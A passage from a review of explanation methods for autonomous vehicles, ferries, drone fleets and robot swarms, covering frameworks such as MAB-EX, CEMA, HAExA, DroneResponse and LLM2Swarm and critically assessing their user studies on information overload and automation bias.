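Suppose a car makes an emergency manoeuvre in sudden extreme weather, and the explanation model doesn't cover that manoeuvre. The build step then fails, and the passenger gets no explanation at the time. MAB-EX includes a *model learning* component for such cases. It can use machine learning to find the cause, or ask experts and other systems, perhaps through a cloud service. Once the model contains the new behaviour, the facility can explain the manoeuvre afterwards or when it next happens. The component also updates the recipient model and can infer, for example, that a driver who keeps asking follow-up questions wants more detail.

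Blumreiter and colleagues sketch all this but don't test it. A learned link may be only a correlation, especially if it was learned from a single rare event. Until someone has checked the link, the facility should tell the passenger that the cause is unknown.

Houzé and colleagues object that MAB-EX treats the control system as a single block. That objection fits this example, where every decision passes through the obstacle controller, whose rules and records are enough to explain it. Blumreiter and colleagues list explanations by several cooperating systems as an open problem, because the systems would need common terms and might have to infer each other's reasons from their behaviour. In a bachelor's thesis, *Validation of the MAB-EX Framework through Requirements Analysis and a Case Study*, Leue (2025) derived 21 user requirements from a traffic management example and found that the requirements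 researchers had explicitly built into MAB-EX did not cover all of them.

### Extracting the model from a specification

Writing an explanation model takes work, so Schwammberger and Klös (2022), in *From Specification Models to Explanation Models*, propose extracting it from the specification that engineers have already used to design and verify the system. Their example is closer to self-organisation than the roadworks example, because the cars decide which of them crosses a junction first by broadcasting their priorities to each other, without a central controller.

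The specification is a *timed automaton*, a diagram of the states a system can be in, the transitions between them and the clocks that limit how long it stays in each. A car in this protocol has four states: far away, crossing ahead, manoeuvre pending and on the crossing. Its priority starts at 0 and rises while it waits. When a crossing is ahead, the car broadcasts its priority and checks whether its path is free. If another car's priority is at least as high, or their paths might collide, it returns to the far-away state. Otherwise it waits for a fixed time, prepares to turn and enters the crossing. While the manoeuvre is pending, only a car whose priority is higher by a large margin, *s*, can make it abort. Emergency vehicles start with a very high priority so that they can make other cars abort.

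A transition has conditions that must hold and actions that follow. The extraction software would search backwards from each action and collect the conditions that lead to it. The result is the first explanation model, EM1. Four further steps adapt EM1 for a passenger who wants to understand unexpected behaviour at the junction.

| Model | What changes | What it then covers |
|---|---|---|
| EM1 | Links each action to its reasons | Broadcasting the priority, preparing, starting, aborting, finishing, and counting manoeuvres |
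| EM2 | Hides actions that don't matter for the question | Everything in EM1 except the counters |
| EM3 | Hides actions that don't matter to a passenger | Starting and aborting |
| EM4 | Adds plain language and traffic rules | The same two actions, with reasons a passenger can understand |
| EM5 | Adapts to one passenger while the car is in use | Depends on her experience and requests |

Suppose *s* is 50, the car's priority is 4 and an ambulance arrives with a priority of 100. The car aborts because 100 is more than 4 + 50. An engineer could use these numbers, but the passenger wouldn't understand them, so in EM4 an expert has added that emergency vehicles have right of way.

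This translation can make a sound explanation unsound, because the condition checks only a number, not the type of vehicle. If an ordinary car's earlier broadcasts got lost and it had waited long enough to reach a priority of 54, the passenger would hear about an emergency vehicle that didn't exist. The designers could prevent this by setting *s* higher than any priority a car can reach by waiting.

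The method also assumes that the specification is complete and correct. Schwammberger and Klös point out that a wrong explanation could at least help engineers find a mistake in the specification. They believe software could do most of the steps, although an expert would probably have to add the traffic rules. They had not implemented the process. If a software update changes the system, the extraction has to run again.

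Each car's model explains only that car's behaviour. A passenger who asks why four cars went first could learn that each had a higher priority, but not how long each had been waiting. To tell her that, her car would have to store the other cars' broadcasts or request the information from those cars. The cars decided their crossing order collectively, and no single car's explanation model contains all the reasons for it.

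### An explainer for every component

Even one car can contain several programs that work on different principles, so a single explanation model may not suit them all. Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, proposes giving each component its own explainer and *black box*, a recorder that stores the data needed to explain that component. The user asks questions through a single interface, which passes them to the explainers and filters the answers according to what the user already knows.

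The paper starts with an inquiry into a self-driving car's collision with a pedestrian. The car has three components. One handles the sensors and basic control, including braking. Another applies rules to common situations, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. The third plans for unusual situations and prioritises avoiding harm to pedestrians, then avoiding damage to occupied vehicles, then avoiding damage to empty vehicles and property.

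The investigator asks why the car didn't stop. It answers that it couldn't, because another car was close behind, and that no alternative manoeuvre was possible. She selects the second part and asks about that. The paper gives only this opening and the final finding, but the inquiry could continue like this:

1. The rules component's explainer reports that a car alongside prevented a lane change, so the component passed the problem to the planner.
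2. The planner's explainer reports that the planner chose to hit the obstacle because the alternatives would have damaged occupied cars. It had no information that the obstacle was a person.
3. This answer contains a reference to the sensing component, where the information about the obstacle came from.
4. The sensing component's explainer reports that it failed to recognise a person because packages hid part of the pedestrian's body.

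The planner followed its priorities correctly, so an explanation that covered only the planner would have missed the error. An investigator can find the error by following the references between answers, as long as each black box records where the component got its information. The investigator can also follow one part of an answer without reading the rest, which would help in any legal inquiry after an accident.

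The interface has to find the right explainer for each question. It could query all of them, use a fixed list of which component performs which actions, or rely on a tag that the car attaches to each action as it happens. Tags work less well for questions about something the car didn't do, because there is no action to tag. In this inquiry, all three components contributed to the car's failure to stop. To explain why the car didn't take some other action, an explainer also needs either a record of the alternatives or a way to rerun the component. For example, it could rerun the sensing component on the same image without the packages. Rerunning components would reduce the amount of data to store, but the explainer would no longer be cleanly separated from the system.

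The design resembles the Spotlight and its local components in the smart home, but one manufacturer can build everything in a car to fit together. The design covers only the car's own components, so no explainer can tell the investigator why the other car was driving so close behind. Winikoff also leaves open what should happen when no single component is responsible, such as when several agents interact by following a protocol. This is the usual situation in a self-organising system. The paper is a proposal, and Winikoff calls for test scenarios and benchmarks to evaluate such designs.

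### Simulating what else could have happened

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents CEMA, a method that needs only a simulator that can predict how a situation might develop, so nobody has to write down causes in advance. Self-driving software often already has such a simulator for planning.

In the main example, another car cuts in front of a self-driving car and then slows down to turn right. The self-driving car changes lanes, and its passenger asks why. CEMA rewinds to a point before the lane change and simulates 100 ways the traffic could have continued. In each simulation, the simulator randomly selects a destination and path for every other vehicle, weighted by likelihood, and the self-driving car responds. CEMA records whether the car changed lanes and what the other vehicles did, and ranks the other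 vehicles' actions by how well they predict the lane change. The idea comes from a psychological theory that people choose causes in a similar way, by imagining alternatives and noticing what tends to go with the outcome.

The table below illustrates this with invented numbers.

| Behaviour of other vehicles | Simulated worlds | Worlds with a lane change | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead slows down | 40 | 36 | 90% |
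| Car ahead does not slow down | 60 | 6 | 10% |
| Oncoming car speeds up | 50 | 21 | 42% |
| Oncoming car does not speed up | 50 | 21 | 42% |

CEMA calculates the ranking with logistic regression, a statistical method that gives each feature a weight. If the two cars behave independently, the weight for the car ahead slowing down is

ln(36/4) − ln(6/54) ≈ 4.4

where 36/4 and 6/54 are the odds of a lane change with and without the slowing. The weight for the oncoming car is zero, so CEMA would leave it out of the explanation.

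These weights show what in the traffic led to the lane change, but not its purpose. To find the purpose, CEMA simulates a second set of worlds that starts just before the lane change, and compares the average results with and without it. Suppose the car never collides in either case, but needs 20 seconds to reach its destination if it changes lanes and 26 if it doesn't. The purpose was then to save time. CEMA first tells the passenger that changing lanes decreases the time to the goal. If she asks why, it adds that the other vehicle is slower and decelerating.

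CEMA also splits each simulated world into the periods before and after the lane change starts. The other car was faster than the self-driving car when it cut in, and slower afterwards. If CEMA averaged that car's speed over both periods, the speed might look unremarkable and CEMA could miss both causes.

The simulator selects the other vehicles' behaviour at random, so a correlation is better evidence of a cause here than it would be in recorded traffic. But one car's actions still tend to occur together. A car that turns right usually also brakes, so the weights can't cleanly separate their effects. The explanation also can't include a cause that never occurs in any simulated world.

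### How well CEMA worked

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four simulated traffic scenarios, including a roundabout and a merge into a queue of cars. The causes it found agreed with expert explanations from an earlier paper on the same driving software, which shares an author with the CEMA paper. When the researchers increased the number of vehicles in the lane-change scenario to 20, CEMA still found the main causes among 180 features, most of them irrelevant. It also found them when the researchers used far fewer than 100 simulated worlds, and when they made the predictions of other vehicles' behaviour less accurate.

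In the user study, 54 people watched animated videos of the scenarios and explained the car's behaviour in their own words. Another 200 people rated CEMA's explanations and the best human ones on a five-point scale. The human explanations scored 0.16 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The participants were not experts, so the result shows that CEMA can match good lay explanations. The study did not test whether reading the explanations helped people predict the car's next move.

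Trust in self-driving cars was 0.11 points higher among participants who had already seen the explanations, but still low. Several participants said they would prefer a more cautious car. CEMA had truthfully explained that the car was saving time, and some disagreed with that priority. Lower trust would be a reasonable response to such an explanation. In *Building Trustworthy Human-Centric Autonomous Systems Via Explanations*, Gyevnar (2024) describes the aim as helping people recognise when to trust a system and when not to, and acknowledges that CEMA doesn't yet do this. CEMA also can't interpret ordinary questions by itself, so the researchers translated each test question into a structured form by hand.

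CEMA explains the decisions of one agent and treats all the others as part of that agent's surroundings. In the merging scenario, one car stops and leaves a gap, and the self-driving car merges into it. CEMA can explain that the self-driving car merged because the other car stopped. It doesn't explain how the two cars arrived at this arrangement, because it accounts for only one car's goals.

The method might extend to joint decisions, because its calculation doesn't require the outcome to be one agent's action. For the ten drones, an engineer could simulate the whole fleet many times, record whether it went east, and look for the early messages that best predict this outcome. But each message has only a small effect, so 100 simulated worlds would probably be too few. The second part of the method, which finds the purpose of an action, would also need a measure of what the whole fleet gained,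 and the drones' rule doesn't include one.

### Vehicles that explain themselves to each other

An explanation can also change a joint decision while there is still time. In *Explain It for Safety*, Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues propose that autonomous vehicles explain themselves to other road users to prevent accidents. In their main example, car A suddenly encounters an obstacle. It can brake but still hit the obstacle, swerve into the roadside posts, or swerve into the opposite lane, where car B is approaching.

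The paper defines a conflict using game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. Two agents are in conflict if each could achieve its own goals by controlling both agents, but no course of action achieves the goals of both. For example, car A needs room in car B's lane. B's goals are to stay safe and keep its speed, and it stays in the middle of its lane because it has assessed the edge as slippery. If that assessment is wrong, the conflict exists only in B's model, and better information could resolve it. If the conflict is real, the cars have to agree which goals to give up.

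The researchers propose a four-step analysis that engineers would carry out during design:

1. Identify outcomes that would make the situation safe enough, such as B keeping to the edge of its lane while A swerves.
2. List the kinds of road user that B could be, with their likely goals and actions. B might come from the same manufacturer, have a certificate that guarantees cooperative behaviour, have no certificate, or have a human driver.
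3. Find out which of these would leave the risk too high without an explanation.
4. Check whether an ideal explanation, which arrives instantly and which B can fully use, would reduce the risk enough.

A certified car would probably try to make room even without an explanation, but it might react too late, so an early explanation would help. An uncertified car might have other priorities and ignore the explanation. The engineers have to find another safety measure if even an ideal explanation doesn't make the situation safe. Otherwise, they still have to show that a real explanation would arrive in time.

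The car would use MAB-EX to produce the explanation while driving. It would monitor what kind of road user it is dealing with and how certain its own information is, then analyse whether an explanation could lower the risk. Its explanation model would contain the reasons for swerving, for example that the opposite lane is fairly clear, the obstacle is too close to brake for and the roadside is blocked. B's software could receive these reasons as data.

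People need shorter messages. In another example, a cyclist is about to join the road in front of an autonomous car, and the researchers recommend the message "Don't merge!" over a sentence about the car being unable to stop in time. The shorter message is sensible, but it contains no reason, so it is a warning and not an explanation by Beyer and colleagues' definition. In the last seconds before a collision, a person may have time only for the warning. The case for explanations is therefore stronger between machines, which can process the reasons quickly.

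The researchers have not yet implemented the approach and suggest a user study in a simulator as a next step. They assume that explanations are honest. If cars routinely made room for any vehicle that reported an emergency, a manufacturer could gain an advantage by exaggerating emergencies, so certification would have to cover the explanations as well as the driving.

### The passenger ferry in Kiel

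The CAPTN initiative in Kiel, Germany, wants to run an autonomous electric passenger ferry across the Kiel Fjord. One of its projects, CAPTN X-FERRY, deals with how the ferry can explain its own behaviour. Beyer and colleagues wrote their review of self-explainability as part of this project.

Passengers on a ferry can't see why it manoeuvres as it does, and they can't get off. *The Ecosystem of Trust (EoT)* (2023) reports on a trial of another autonomous ferry, which suddenly stopped on the water for no clear reason. The passengers felt uncertain and strongly wanted to know what was happening at all times. The crew or a remote operator would have different questions. If the ferry stopped for a sailing boat, a passenger might be satisfied to know it was letting the boat pass. A navigator would want to know which collision rule applied, how close the boat would have come and how certain the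 software's identification of the boat was.

The partners have built a research catamaran, the *MS Wavelab*, and a digital test area on the fjord, and have completed two years of trials, according to Schifffahrt und Technik's *Start der dritten Phase* (2026). A control centre opened in 2023. Cyprus Shipping News' *Clean Autonomous Public Transportation Network control center opened* (2023) describes a dashboard there that shows available bandwidth, component status and energy supply. This helps an operator monitor the vessel, but she still has to work out why it turned or stopped.

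The company Anschütz has tested a collision avoidance system as part of CAPTN. marineforum's *Autonomous seafaring* reports that the system's assessments and recommendations matched those of the navigators who accompanied the tests. That is encouraging evidence about the system's decisions, but it doesn't show whether the system could explain them, since it could recommend the same manoeuvre as a navigator for different reasons.

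The explanations are at an earlier stage. X-FERRY is developing them for nautical staff and passengers. Hochschule Flensburg's *WUD Challenge 2025* invited participants to improve a first demonstration version for passengers, using feedback the project had already collected. The resulting dashboard might one day appear in a ticket app, at ferry stops or on screens on board.

The ferry service is also only planned so far. In 2026 the German government granted €3.3 million for a third phase, which is to prepare for real operation. According to Schifffahrt und Technik, the remaining work includes better manoeuvring, sensors on the shore, navigation that complies with the collision rules, proof that the AI is safe, and official approval. *Autonome Wasserfahrzeuge* (2026), by nexus Institut, finds that autonomous vessels in Germany are mostly at the stage of research, tests and demonstrations.

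A single ferry is one agent in traffic, so methods like MAB-EX and CEMA could in principle explain its behaviour. The system in CAPTN's longer-term plan would be harder to explain, because it links on-demand ferries with a network of connected buses. If a ferry left late because it was waiting for passengers from a delayed bus, its records might show only that it had received a request to wait. The reason for the request would be in the records of the bus, or of whatever had delayed the bus.

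## Drone fleets and how much explanation an operator can use

A person supervising ten drones may get too many explanations to use, even if each one is good, because several can arrive within a few seconds while she is also watching the map. The swarm experts surveyed by Naiseh and colleagues wanted tools to summarise the agents' reports. Two research programmes have tested how much explanation people can use in this situation, one with delivery drones and one with drones that search for people.

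### An assistant between the drones and the operator

Mualla and colleagues designed the Human-Agent Explainability Architecture (HAExA) for people who supervise remote robots. In their example, a client requests a delivery, and the drones near the package decide among themselves which one will take it, based on factors such as distance and battery. Each drone is a belief-desire-intention agent that sends explanations to an assistant program. The assistant revises and filters them, then shows the result to the operator, who can't control the drones.

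A drone sends an explanation only when something significant has changed. To decide this, it compares its current beliefs, B, with its previous ones:

ΔB = (B \ B_old) ∪ (B_old \ B)

The drone sends an explanation if the set of beliefs it has gained or lost is larger than a threshold. It makes the same comparison for its intentions.

A normal explanation gives the drone's next step and sometimes the reason, for example that it is moving to a charging station because its battery is low. If the drone has to abandon its plan, it sends a contrastive explanation, which compares its new step with the abandoned plan, since that is probably what the operator expected. For example, it reports that it is moving towards package 2 instead of package 1 because another drone has delivered package 1.

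The assistant receives explanations from every drone, so it can detect when two drones send conflicting information, or add information that one drone lacked. This makes it similar to the outside observer that Yan and colleagues thought an emergent organisation needs. But each explanation still concerns a single drone, so the operator learns that another drone delivered package 1 but not why the drones gave it that job.

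HAExA has two kinds of filter. With the *static* filter, each drone gives each of its explanations a priority, and the assistant discards those below a fixed threshold. The *adaptive* filter depends on how many explanations there are to show. It has three thresholds, which the table below illustrates with invented values of 5, 10 and 15.

| Explanations to show | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
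| Up to 5 | Shows them all in full |
| 6 to 10 | Turns contrastive explanations into normal ones |
| 11 to 15 | Reduces the number of explanations but keeps the contrasts |
| More than 15 | Reduces the number and removes the contrasts |

Removing a contrast means leaving out words such as "instead of package 1". The operator can often infer them, so the loss is usually small. But if several plans fail at once, many explanations may arrive together, and she may then especially want to know what is no longer happening.

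### What filtering did for viewers

Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues, in *Human-agent Explainability* (2020), showed simulated deliveries to 27 technology students. Eleven saw no explanations, eight saw all of them, and eight saw only those that passed a static filter. The students who saw explanations rated their understanding higher than those who saw none (median 4 against 3 on a five-point scale). They also agreed more strongly that watching once was enough to understand the simulation (4 against 2). Both differences were statistically significant.

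The evidence for filtering was weaker. In the last sequence, which had ten drones and 16 packages, students who saw every explanation were more likely to find them too detailed (3.5 against 2.5). They also tended to agree more that watching once was enough (4 against 3), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Mualla and colleagues concluded that filtering improves understanding when there is too much detail, but their results show only that students noticed the excess. The one comparison of understanding tended to favour showing every explanation. Both results are weak because each group had only eight people.

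In the larger study, published in 2021, 90 volunteers watched videos online. Mualla and colleagues divided them into three groups of 30, and every group received filtered explanations. The last sequence lasted 95 seconds and showed ten drones, 27 packages and nine unexpected situations. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 to 5, and the average estimates of what happened across all the sequences.

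| Measure | Static filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten drones were not overwhelming | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2.63 |
| Watching once was enough | 2.87 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| The simulation helped me understand it | 3.13 | 3.87 | 4.33 |
| My understanding of the simulation | 3.23 | 3.77 | 4.23 |
| The explanation improved my understanding | 2.83 | 3.70 | 4.20 |
| The explanation had enough detail | 2.57 | 3.53 | 3.57 |
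| Estimated deliveries (actual number: 30) | 15.0 | 20.1 | 24.1 |
| Estimated problems (actual number: 12) | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.9 |

The group with both the adaptive filter and contrasts gave significantly better ratings than the static-filter group on all six questions. The group with only the adaptive filter did so on three: whether the simulation helped, whether the explanation improved understanding, and whether it had enough detail.

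Adding contrasts to the adaptive filter made no significant difference to any rating. The group with contrasts was about half a point ahead on the four questions about understanding, but groups of 30 are too small to detect such a gap reliably, so the study leaves open whether contrasts help. Mualla and colleagues conclude that designers can use contrasts without fear of overwhelming people. A null result alone wouldn't justify that, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the first question ran from 0.4 points worse to 1.0 points better, so any harm was probably modest.

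Showing less was probably not the only reason the adaptive filter helped. The static-filter group felt most overwhelmed and was least satisfied with the amount of detail, which suggests that a fixed threshold removed some useful explanations and let distracting ones through. Ten drones were still a lot for everyone. Even the best group's average of 2.63 was below the neutral midpoint of 3.

The study measured trust with five questions, covering confidence, predictability, reliability, efficiency and wariness. No two groups differed significantly on any of them. Mualla and colleagues suggest that trust takes longer to develop than a short experiment allows.

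The estimates are more objective than the ratings, and the same group did better on both. The estimates also show that people overestimated their understanding. The group with contrasts missed about a third of the problems but rated its understanding at 4.23 out of 5. Counting problems shows whether people noticed them, not whether they understood the causes. Nobody in either study had to make a decision about the drones.

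### Explanations during an emergency search

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) presents explanations designed for operators who may have to intervene. In its emergency search system, DroneResponse, each drone adapts its own behaviour, for example by flying lower and slower in mist or by following a person it has detected. A central air traffic service helps the drones synchronise, so DroneResponse is less self-organising than the ten drones in the first section. As with those drones, though, operators have to follow several autonomous drones at once.

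Explanations appear on the screen automatically, because events happen too fast for the operator to ask for them. Each explanation gives the event, the drone's response and the reason for it. For example, a drone might report that it detected mist and is flying lower to see better. An early version added details such as the new speed and altitude. When 26 students tried it, 83 per cent couldn't understand or check all the events happening at once.

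The researchers then moved a short description of the event and the response next to the drone on the map. A larger box with the relevant video frames now appeared only when the drone's confidence in its decision was below a threshold. If a drone needed manual control, an icon blinked.

They tested this version with five recorded simulations of about 90 seconds each. The workload scores in the table come from a standard questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index.

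| Video | What the drones reported | Explanation | Mission status judged correctly | Median workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | One drone: a person who wasn't there | Short | 23% | 66 |
| V2 | One drone: real mist | Short | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| V3 | Two drones: a real person, and mist that wasn't there | Short | 39.5% | 86 |
| V4 | Two drones: a real person, and mist that wasn't there | Detailed | 32% | 84.5 |
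| V5 | Two drones: a mechanical failure and a new route | Includes a blinking request for control | 49% | 74 |

The percentages and workload scores come from 78 crowd workers without drone experience, who each watched one of five videos, assigned at random. Seven people with one to five years' experience, including pilots, developers and researchers, watched all five. After a drone had explained its behaviour, the experimenters froze the video and asked viewers about the situation.

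When one drone correctly reported mist, everyone understood what it was doing and why. Two simultaneous events were harder to follow. With short explanations, 64 per cent of the crowd workers understood both events and the drones' responses, compared with 48 per cent with detailed explanations. With detailed explanations, only a quarter noticed that one drone had switched from searching to tracking. Six of the seven experts were aware of both responses when the explanations were short.

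The gap between 64 and 48 per cent is consistent with information overload but is weak evidence for it. With 78 people spread over five videos, the gap amounts to only a few people and could easily be due to chance. Workload was also no lower with short explanations (86) than with detailed ones (84.5).

Workload was lower in V5, although two events also happened at once. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang attribute this to viewers not having to switch between the map and the video to understand the situation. If they are right, screen layout affects workload more than explanation length does. But V5 also had no false report to interpret, which could also have lowered workload. The blinking request worked well with the experts, as all but one noticed the failure and said they would have taken control.

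### Did explanations make automation bias worse?

People did much worse when a drone was wrong. Crowd workers were correct about the mission status 23 per cent of the time in V1 and 62.5 per cent in V2. Five of the seven experts believed the false detection of a person in V1. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made automation bias worse.

The study can't show this, because every video included an explanation. Perhaps just as many people would have believed a person was there if the drone had silently started tracking something. To find out, the study would have needed a group that saw the same mistake without an explanation.

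Apart from whether the drone was right, V1 and V2 also differ in what viewers had to recognise to check its claim, which was a small object on the ground in V1 and mist in V2. The crowd workers made ten comments about the difficulty of recognising objects in the V1 video and only one about V2. In V1, 81 per cent of them looked at the drone's video or mentioned wanting to. Many were therefore willing to check the drone's claim but may have been unable to see that it was wrong, which would not be automation bias.

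V3 and V4 are a better comparison because they contain the same types of event and one false report each. Viewers judged 39.5 per cent of the mission status correctly with short explanations and 32 per cent with detailed ones. This fits the researchers' claim, but the difference is small, and information overload could explain it just as well.

The choice of participants may have made the bias look stronger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used crowd workers who had no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their real work. The crowd workers in the DroneResponse study received $2 and had little reason to watch the video carefully. The experts' mistakes are harder to dismiss, although the experts were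 also only watching a recording.

The rule for when to show details has a clearer weakness. The video frames appear only when the drone is unsure, so an operator gets less evidence about a drone that is confidently wrong. In V3, a drone was confident about mist that didn't exist, and the screen showed only the short explanation. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend also considering how much a mistake would affect the mission. A reported sighting of a person would then deserve evidence even if the drone was confident, because a false sighting could divert it from the search.

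### What to leave out

Both programmes favour short explanations, and their findings on length differ partly because they added different kinds of information. The detailed explanations in DroneResponse included speeds and altitudes, which the operator rarely needs at once. The contrasts in HAExA gave the reason a plan had changed, and they didn't noticeably overwhelm people. Designers should therefore cut technical details before reasons.

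Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest a limit of four pieces of information, because their participants reported four details correctly on average. This is a useful starting point, but they didn't compare explanations with three, four and five pieces. Some details also matter more than others, so an operator who remembers four facts about the mist may still miss the person.

Testing what people know is more reliable than asking whether they understood. In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) asked 31 people to guide 20 simulated robots towards a target while keeping them away from hazards. They paused each task twice to ask factual questions, and afterwards had people rate their own awareness. On the second attempt, people who answered more questions correctly also tended to get the robots closer to the target (the correlation between score and remaining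 distance was −0.61). Self-rated awareness had no significant correlation with performance.

The correlation between measured and self-rated awareness was −0.51, so people with higher measured awareness tended to rate their own awareness lower. The paper describes this as agreement between the two measures, but it is the opposite. This is a reason to give more weight to the estimates in the HAExA study than to the ratings.

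Of the three levels of situational awareness in the study, perceiving the situation (−0.64) and predicting what would happen next (−0.60) were more strongly related to performance than comprehending it (−0.32). The comprehension questions were about things like speed and distance, not the robots' reasons, so this result doesn't show that explanations are useless. But an explanation that hides part of the map could reduce an operator's awareness more than it improves it.

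*OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) studied pilots who supervise delivery drones for the company Wing. The pilots looked most at a display of other air traffic and second most at Wing's own interface. An explanation would have to compete with both for their attention.

### When to show an explanation

Neither programme tested the timing of explanations. In both, explanations appear on screen soon after an event, and crowd workers in the DroneResponse study complained most often that things happened too fast. One expert found the weather alerts confusing and suggested focusing on critical events. The display could delay a report of mist while the operator checks a possible sighting, but a delayed explanation may be out of date by the time it appears.

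*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that operators' recent workload affects how they rate their current workload. In two online studies, 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and participants reported its colour and rated their workload. When the number of drones fell slightly from one clip to the next, workload tended to be the same or higher than when the number had stayed constant. This effect was absent after larger changes. Small changes had little effect on accuracy.

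HAExA's adaptive filter responds to the current number of explanations, not to how many the operator has just read. It could therefore show more detail as soon as the number falls, while the operator is still tired from the busy period. Hunt and colleagues' results are reason enough to test a short delay before showing more detail, but they are modest and come from a simple monitoring task, so they don't establish that the delay would help.

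An operator also shouldn't have to remember explanations that have disappeared. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping past data and decisions available for reference. If the display held back the report of mist while she dealt with the sighting, she could read it afterwards.

### Evidence the operator can check

The HAExA studies tested how well people understood the simulation, not whether they could detect a false explanation, so they don't show whether explanations help people notice mistakes. DroneResponse gave viewers some evidence to check, but checking took time. When two events happened together, most crowd workers looked at one drone's video, and only about 20 per cent looked at both. Some of those who saw detailed explanations used the pictures in the box instead of the video.

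Effort also affects whether people correct mistakes in other settings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if that took extra work, or if they viewed AI more favourably. This is a reason to show a drone operator a clear picture of the supposed person next to the explanation.

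Agrawal and Cleland-Huang expect that encouraging operators to inspect such a picture would work better than showing only a confidence score. This seems plausible, since the score comes from the same system that may have made the mistake. But they haven't tested it, and checking every picture would add to the operator's workload. It would also help only with mistakes visible in a picture, and a picture can't show whether the drones divided up the search area well.

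### What changes in a larger fleet

Good filtering matters more as the fleet grows, because the operator can no longer follow every drone. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested this with six professional pilots, who supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The pilots wore a headset that showed a 3D miniature of the area, with the drones, their routes and any warnings.

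Operators could supervise five to ten drones and maintain situational awareness. With more drones, their workload rose and they mostly reacted to exceptions instead of following the whole fleet. An operator who works this way depends on the alerts, so she may never learn of a problem that the filter keeps out of them.

Drawing an operator's attention to one drone can distract her from the others. An earlier version of FleetScape automatically zoomed in on the selected drone and followed it, but the pilots said this disrupted their awareness of the rest of the mission, so the researchers replaced it with a gentler movement. A large explanation box could be similarly disruptive. FleetScape displays the drones' status and warnings, not the reasons for their decisions, so the study doesn't show whether explanations would let a pilot supervise more drones.

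### Summaries written by a robot

A language model could reduce an operator's reading by combining many reports into one summary. In *LLM2Swarm*, Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2024) propose giving every robot in a swarm its own language model. The robots exchange messages in ordinary language, and an operator can ask one of them for a summary of the swarm's activities and results so far.

In one simulation, robots move around a field and work out together whether it contains more crops or more weeds. In one test, a faulty robot detected only weeds. The others detected that its readings didn't match theirs and suggested an investigation, although they had no information about what kind of fault to expect. In another test, the robots reported an injured person and requested human help.

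Unlike HAExA, which uses a separate assistant, this approach has a member of the swarm provide the summary. If that robot has missed messages, its summary will be incomplete. A stronger language model would write a better summary but couldn't include messages the robot never received. Strobel and colleagues point out that a swarm can split into groups that lose contact with each other. A robot in one group could then give a fluent summary of "the swarm" that leaves out the robots in the other group. The operator might also ask the faulty robot, whose account of the field could be wrong.

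Messages in ordinary language are easier for people to read and audit than codes. But a message may not give the real reason for a robot's action, so a summary can report the messages accurately and still be wrong about why the robot acted. To check a summary, the operator would need links from each statement to the messages and sensor readings behind it.

Swarm size and model speed are further problems. A larger swarm produces more messages for each model to process, and language models tend to be wordy. In the simulation, the robots used GPT-4o on external computers. Strobel and colleagues also ran a much smaller model on a cheap computer suitable for a robot, where it produced 10 to 12 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 100-word summary would take roughly 12 seconds, a large part of the half-minute an operator might have.

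LLM2Swarm is a proof of concept, and its demonstrations involved no user study. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) notes that an earlier language-model interface for a drone team also lacked one. Later systems have involved users, but mainly to test how people give instructions. *SwarmChat* (Eumi, Abbass and Marcus, 2025) reports high user satisfaction in a preliminary evaluation of a system that turns typed or spoken requests into swarm commands.

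*Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system that helps people plan a swarm's tasks and displays the plan's progress. Eighteen volunteers, three of whom had relevant expertise, tested it. They felt more pressure when part of a plan failed and they had to consult the language model again. A summary would be especially useful then, but it would also give the operator something else to read. To find out whether it helps, researchers could interrupt a mission after a failure and compare what operators know when they have a summary, filtered explanations from the drones, or only the map.

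## Robot teams that learned to act without a central controller

Most of the agents discussed so far follow rules or plans that people wrote, so an explanation can refer to those rules or plans. In *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, several agents learn from rewards how to act together. A robot might receive a reward for putting out a fire. Each agent gradually adjusts its *policy*, which determines how likely it is to take each action in a given situation. The policy is usually a neural network, which hides the reasons for an action, as in the web application that learned when to add servers. The agents also adapt to each other's habits. A robot may learn to wait beside a heavy obstacle because a teammate usually comes to help, although nobody programmed it to wait.

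In a centralised team, one joint policy receives everything the robots observe and chooses all their actions, whereas each robot in a decentralised team has its own policy and acts on its own observations. Developers can still train a decentralised team with shared information before the robots act separately. Kayla Boggess, Sarit Kraus and Lu Feng have developed explanations for both kinds of team.

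### Teams with one joint policy

*Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) started with centralised teams. Its software builds a simplified map from the observed behaviour of a trained team. Each state on the map records which tasks each robot has detected or completed, and each transition has a probability based on how often it occurred. For three robots that had to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire, the map had 63 states and 577 transitions. The software finds the most probable path through the map and shows it as a chart of which robots do which task, in order.

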